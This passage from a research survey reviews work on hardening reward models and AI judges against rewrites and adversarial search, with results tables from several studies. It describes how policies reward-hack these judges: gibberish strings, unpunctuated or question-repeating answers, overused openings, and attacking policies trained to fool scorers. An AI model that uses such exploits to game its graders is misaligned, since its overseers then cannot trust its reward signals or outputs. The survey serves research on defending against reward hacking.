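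In principle, a tester could cover both kinds of exploitation by allowing more rewrites. If the judge should grade only correctness, replacing one wrong answer with another shouldn't change its verdict, just as replacing a wrong answer with "{" shouldn't. A judge that is invariant over this larger set of rewrites must accept either every wrong answer to a question or none, so a policy can't gain by swapping one wrong answer for another. But the tester would need gold labels to know which answers are wrong, and with those labels could simply measure how often the judge accepts wrong ones.

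## Training judges on sampled rewrites and on searched ones

The judges in those comparisons differed in size, accuracy and training as well as in invariance. A more direct test is to train two versions of the same judge, one to be more invariant, and compare how well they resist a search for verdict flips. Researchers have done this by training judges on randomly sampled rewrites and on examples found by a search.

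### Penalizing different scores for a paraphrase

After building their test suite, Wu and colleagues trained a more invariant reward model. Let R(y) be the model's score for an answer y, s the rating in the training data, and y′ a paraphrase of y. Standard training minimizes the squared error, (R(y) − s)². Wu and colleagues added a regularizer, an extra term that penalizes any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase:

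loss = (R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))².

They set the weight α to 10. For comparison, they also trained a model with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more example with the same rating:

loss = (R(y) − s)² + (R(y′) − s)².

If a model scores both versions one point too high, the regularized loss is 1 and the augmentation loss is 2. If it scores the original one point too high and the paraphrase one point too low, the augmentation loss is still 2, but the regularized loss rises to 1 + 10 × 4 = 41. The regularized loss therefore penalizes inconsistency much more than ordinary error.

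These are the ranking accuracies on the original RewardBench pairs and on the rewritten ones:

| Category | Standard model, original and rewritten | Regularized model, original and rewritten | Drop, standard and regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% | 15.3, 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% | 16.6, 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% | 9.2, 5.8 |
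| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% | 20.7, 15.8 |

The drop shrank in every category, but part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original answers. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, 4.3 from better accuracy on rewritten answers and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the regularized model was less accurate on both original and rewritten answers, and the drop shrank only because accuracy on the originals fell further. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data consists of open-ended conversations and contains no explicit safety examples. Data augmentation reduced the drop less, leaving it at 12.2 points on Chat and 18.2 on Reasoning.

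The regularizer used only paraphrases, but the model also became more robust to the other kinds of rewrite. On Reasoning, the average drop for those other kinds fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop for paraphrases rose from 4.9 to 5.5. The training seems to have made the model less sensitive to changes in general, rather than teaching it to recognize paraphrases.

Wu and colleagues then used both models to choose the best of 64 answers, and to choose answers for fine-tuning another model. Answers obtained with the regularized model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard model. Better accuracy on ordinary answers probably doesn't explain this, since the regularized model was less accurate on the original RewardBench pairs. The result is some of the best evidence that invariance itself makes a judge more useful. However, the grader was also an AI model,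 Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and it had written the training paraphrases. Best-of-64 selection also moves a policy by at most 3.17 nats of KL divergence, so the test provides little evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

### Training on changes that should matter

A penalty on score differences can also make a judge ignore differences in quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* by using two kinds of training pair. In one, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in a single respect that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, two answers are paired with a question that neither addresses, and the reward model learns to score them equally. For example, two answers about ocean animals are equally useless if the question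 is about tax law, even if one is longer and better formatted.

None of this training targeted the rewrites in *reWordBench*. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced that suite because it had not been released, and their main model beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite. Most of its advantage, though, came from higher accuracy in general, not from resistance to rewriting. A version trained on examples written by an open-weight model fell from an average accuracy of 85.2% on RewardBench to 67.9% on the rewritten pairs. The strongest baseline, RRM, which trains on random answers from other questions, fell from 82.5% to 64.7%. That version's lead over RRM grew only slightly after rewriting, so it was only slightly less fragile.

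Srivastava and colleagues also used their model for best-of-n selection, with GPT-4 comparing the answers it selected with those RRM selected. Excluding ties, their model won about two-thirds of comparisons at every n, a steady advantage under sampling. Its overall win rate rose from 28% with four candidates to 45% with 32, but RRM's also rose, from 14% to 22%, because there were fewer ties. The increase therefore doesn't show that robustness matters more as selection gets stronger. The study doesn't include a directed search.

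### Worst-of-k training on images

The clearest comparison of training on random examples and training on harder ones comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained classifiers on rotated and shifted images. Random augmentation applies one random change to each image. Worst-of-k training draws k random changes and uses the one the classifier handles worst.

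Suppose 5% of the possible changes to an image make the classifier wrong about it. Random augmentation draws such a change 5% of the time, while worst-of-10 training finds at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Worst-of-10 training therefore trains more often on the changes that cause errors.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods with and without a penalty for changing the prediction. They measured accuracy under the worst of the same 775 combinations of rotation and shift that Engstrom and colleagues had used:

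| Training | CIFAR-10 (small images) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 19% |
| Random changes | 58% | 83% |
| Random changes, with penalty | 73% | 91% |
| Worst of ten | 71% | 90% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 77% | 93% |

Worst-of-10 training clearly beat random augmentation, but adding the penalty to random augmentation helped about as much. Combining worst-of-10 training with the penalty worked best. Raising k from 10 to 20 added little.

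This favorable result for random changes may not hold for judges. Rotations and shifts have only three dimensions, so random draws cover them fairly well. Rewrites of a text vary much more, and worst-of-k training can't include a pattern that the sampling distribution never produces.

### Training a policy to find a judge's errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced sampling with reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write poor answers that a target reward model scores highly. Since they had no gold labels for these answers, they used a second reward model as a rough guide to quality. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, the attacker's reward is

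R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ exceeds a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same question. The constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so above the threshold the attacker gains mainly by lowering the second model's score. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 2 with both earns −18. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the success rate in a test with simulated preferences fell from 93% to 16%.

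They attacked three leading reward models and asked human annotators and AI graders whether the high-scoring answers really were worse than the alternatives:

| Target | Adv-RM, human annotators | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as grader | Synonym replacement, human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 82% | 18% |

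The attacker found a different weakness in each model. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to answers without punctuation. Tests on synonyms would have missed most of these weaknesses. The human figures come from only about 50 answers per method, but the gap between the methods is large.

For Llama-Nemotron, human annotators counted more than three times as many successful attacks as the AI grader did. Part of the gap may come from the stricter rule for AI graders, which had to prefer the same answer in both orders. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that some answers fooled the AI graders. That is a reason to be cautious about the best-of-n results above, which depend entirely on AI graders.

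To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these poor answers with better ordinary ones, added the pairs to the original training data and retrained the model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained with the hardened model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one. Training with the hardened model was also more stable than with RRM, which suggests that searched examples helped more than random ones. The best policy was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

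It is encouraging that the attack failed after two rounds, but the attacker searches for answers on which two reward models disagree. If both models overrate the same poor answer, the attacker isn't rewarded for writing it, but an ordinary policy still is.

### A fresh search against a hardened judge

Paraphrase training transfers much less well to directed search than to other sampled rewrites. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models in several ways and then attacked them. For each of 100 prompts, they edited three rejected answers until the reward model scored them above the good answer. The search kept the best edits at each step and could score about 131,000 versions of each answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, counting a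 failure as 512:

| Extra training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) |
| Character and word edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) |
| Four methods combined, without paraphrases | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) |

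After paraphrase training, the search needed about a quarter to a third more edits but succeeded almost as often. Training on edits that resemble the attack helped more, and some of that protection carried over to other attacks. No method came close to stopping the swaps suggested by a language model. Tamber and colleagues counted every reversal as an error, though some of those swaps may have improved the answer.

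The earlier synonym example shows how training can help a lot against sampling but little against search. The judge in that example has an additive score and accepts an answer that contains six particular words. Suppose training raises the requirement to seven, with each word still adding one point. A random rewrite is now five times less likely to flip the verdict, so a sampled test would show a large improvement, but a search that optimizes one slot at a time still needs only 81 queries.

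Paraphrase training penalizes any difference in score, while training on edits penalizes an edit only if it raises the score. This one-sided penalty targets rewarded flips, so it may account for some of the benefit of training on edits over paraphrase training.

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with the combined reward model. An AI grader preferred these policies' answers in about 46% of comparisons with policies trained with the standard model, and preferred the standard policies' answers in 39% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty and the strength of the extra training. The policies trained with the combined model also stayed closer to their starting point. The researchers didn't train a policy with the paraphrase-trained model, so their results can't show whether the difference in search results matters for training.

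Sampling can also miss a weakness when the judge already handles random examples correctly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave a top-ranked reward model random strings of tokens, and none scored higher than an answer written by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring gibberish, and 97.6% to 100% of the results scored higher than GPT-5's answers. The model already rejected random gibberish, so training it to do so would have taught it very little. An ordinary policy is less likely to find these strings, because the attack converted the attacker's normal text into gibberish before scoring it.

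### New policies and new exploits

Hardening a judge can help even when attacks still succeed, because the exploit may gain less than before. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write one answer to exploit a grading rubric and an honest answer without seeing the rubric. They then added criteria that favored the honest answer and attacked again. The new attack succeeded in 247 of 293 cases, but the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

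The success rate is high partly because an attack counts as successful unless the honest answer leads by at least 0.20. A policy that can write the honest answer gains nothing from an exploit that scores no higher, but if the policy can write only worse answers, the exploit can still earn the highest reward in its group. Dai and colleagues found that adding the attack and repair steps to an otherwise similar training process raised the final policy's score by 2.7 points on a physician-written medical benchmark.

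The most relevant test of a hardened judge is to train a model against it. *AdvJudge-Zero* did this with a judge hardened on errors found by a search, using ten training runs on each of two mathematics datasets. The judge did not collapse into frequent false positives in any of these runs. Without hardening, it did so in five runs on one dataset and three on the other.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues had less success with retraining in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They built about 15,000 training pairs from exploits that earlier policies had used and added them to about 30,000 original pairs. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the original on ordinary test pairs, but a new policy still learned to exploit it, mostly through different behaviors. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they blocked a single pattern.

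Some of these behaviors would be hard to find by testing individual answers. In clinical counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during training. One such reply is harmless, so a judge that accepts it hasn't made an obvious error, but the policy uses the same opening in too many conversations.

Baldo and colleagues therefore kept searching while the policy trained. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one to a list of penalized habits. Another model checked every answer against the list, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5. Without the penalties, the policy's score on a counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked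 at 3.92 and fell only to 3.80. The penalties also improved results with the retrained reward model.
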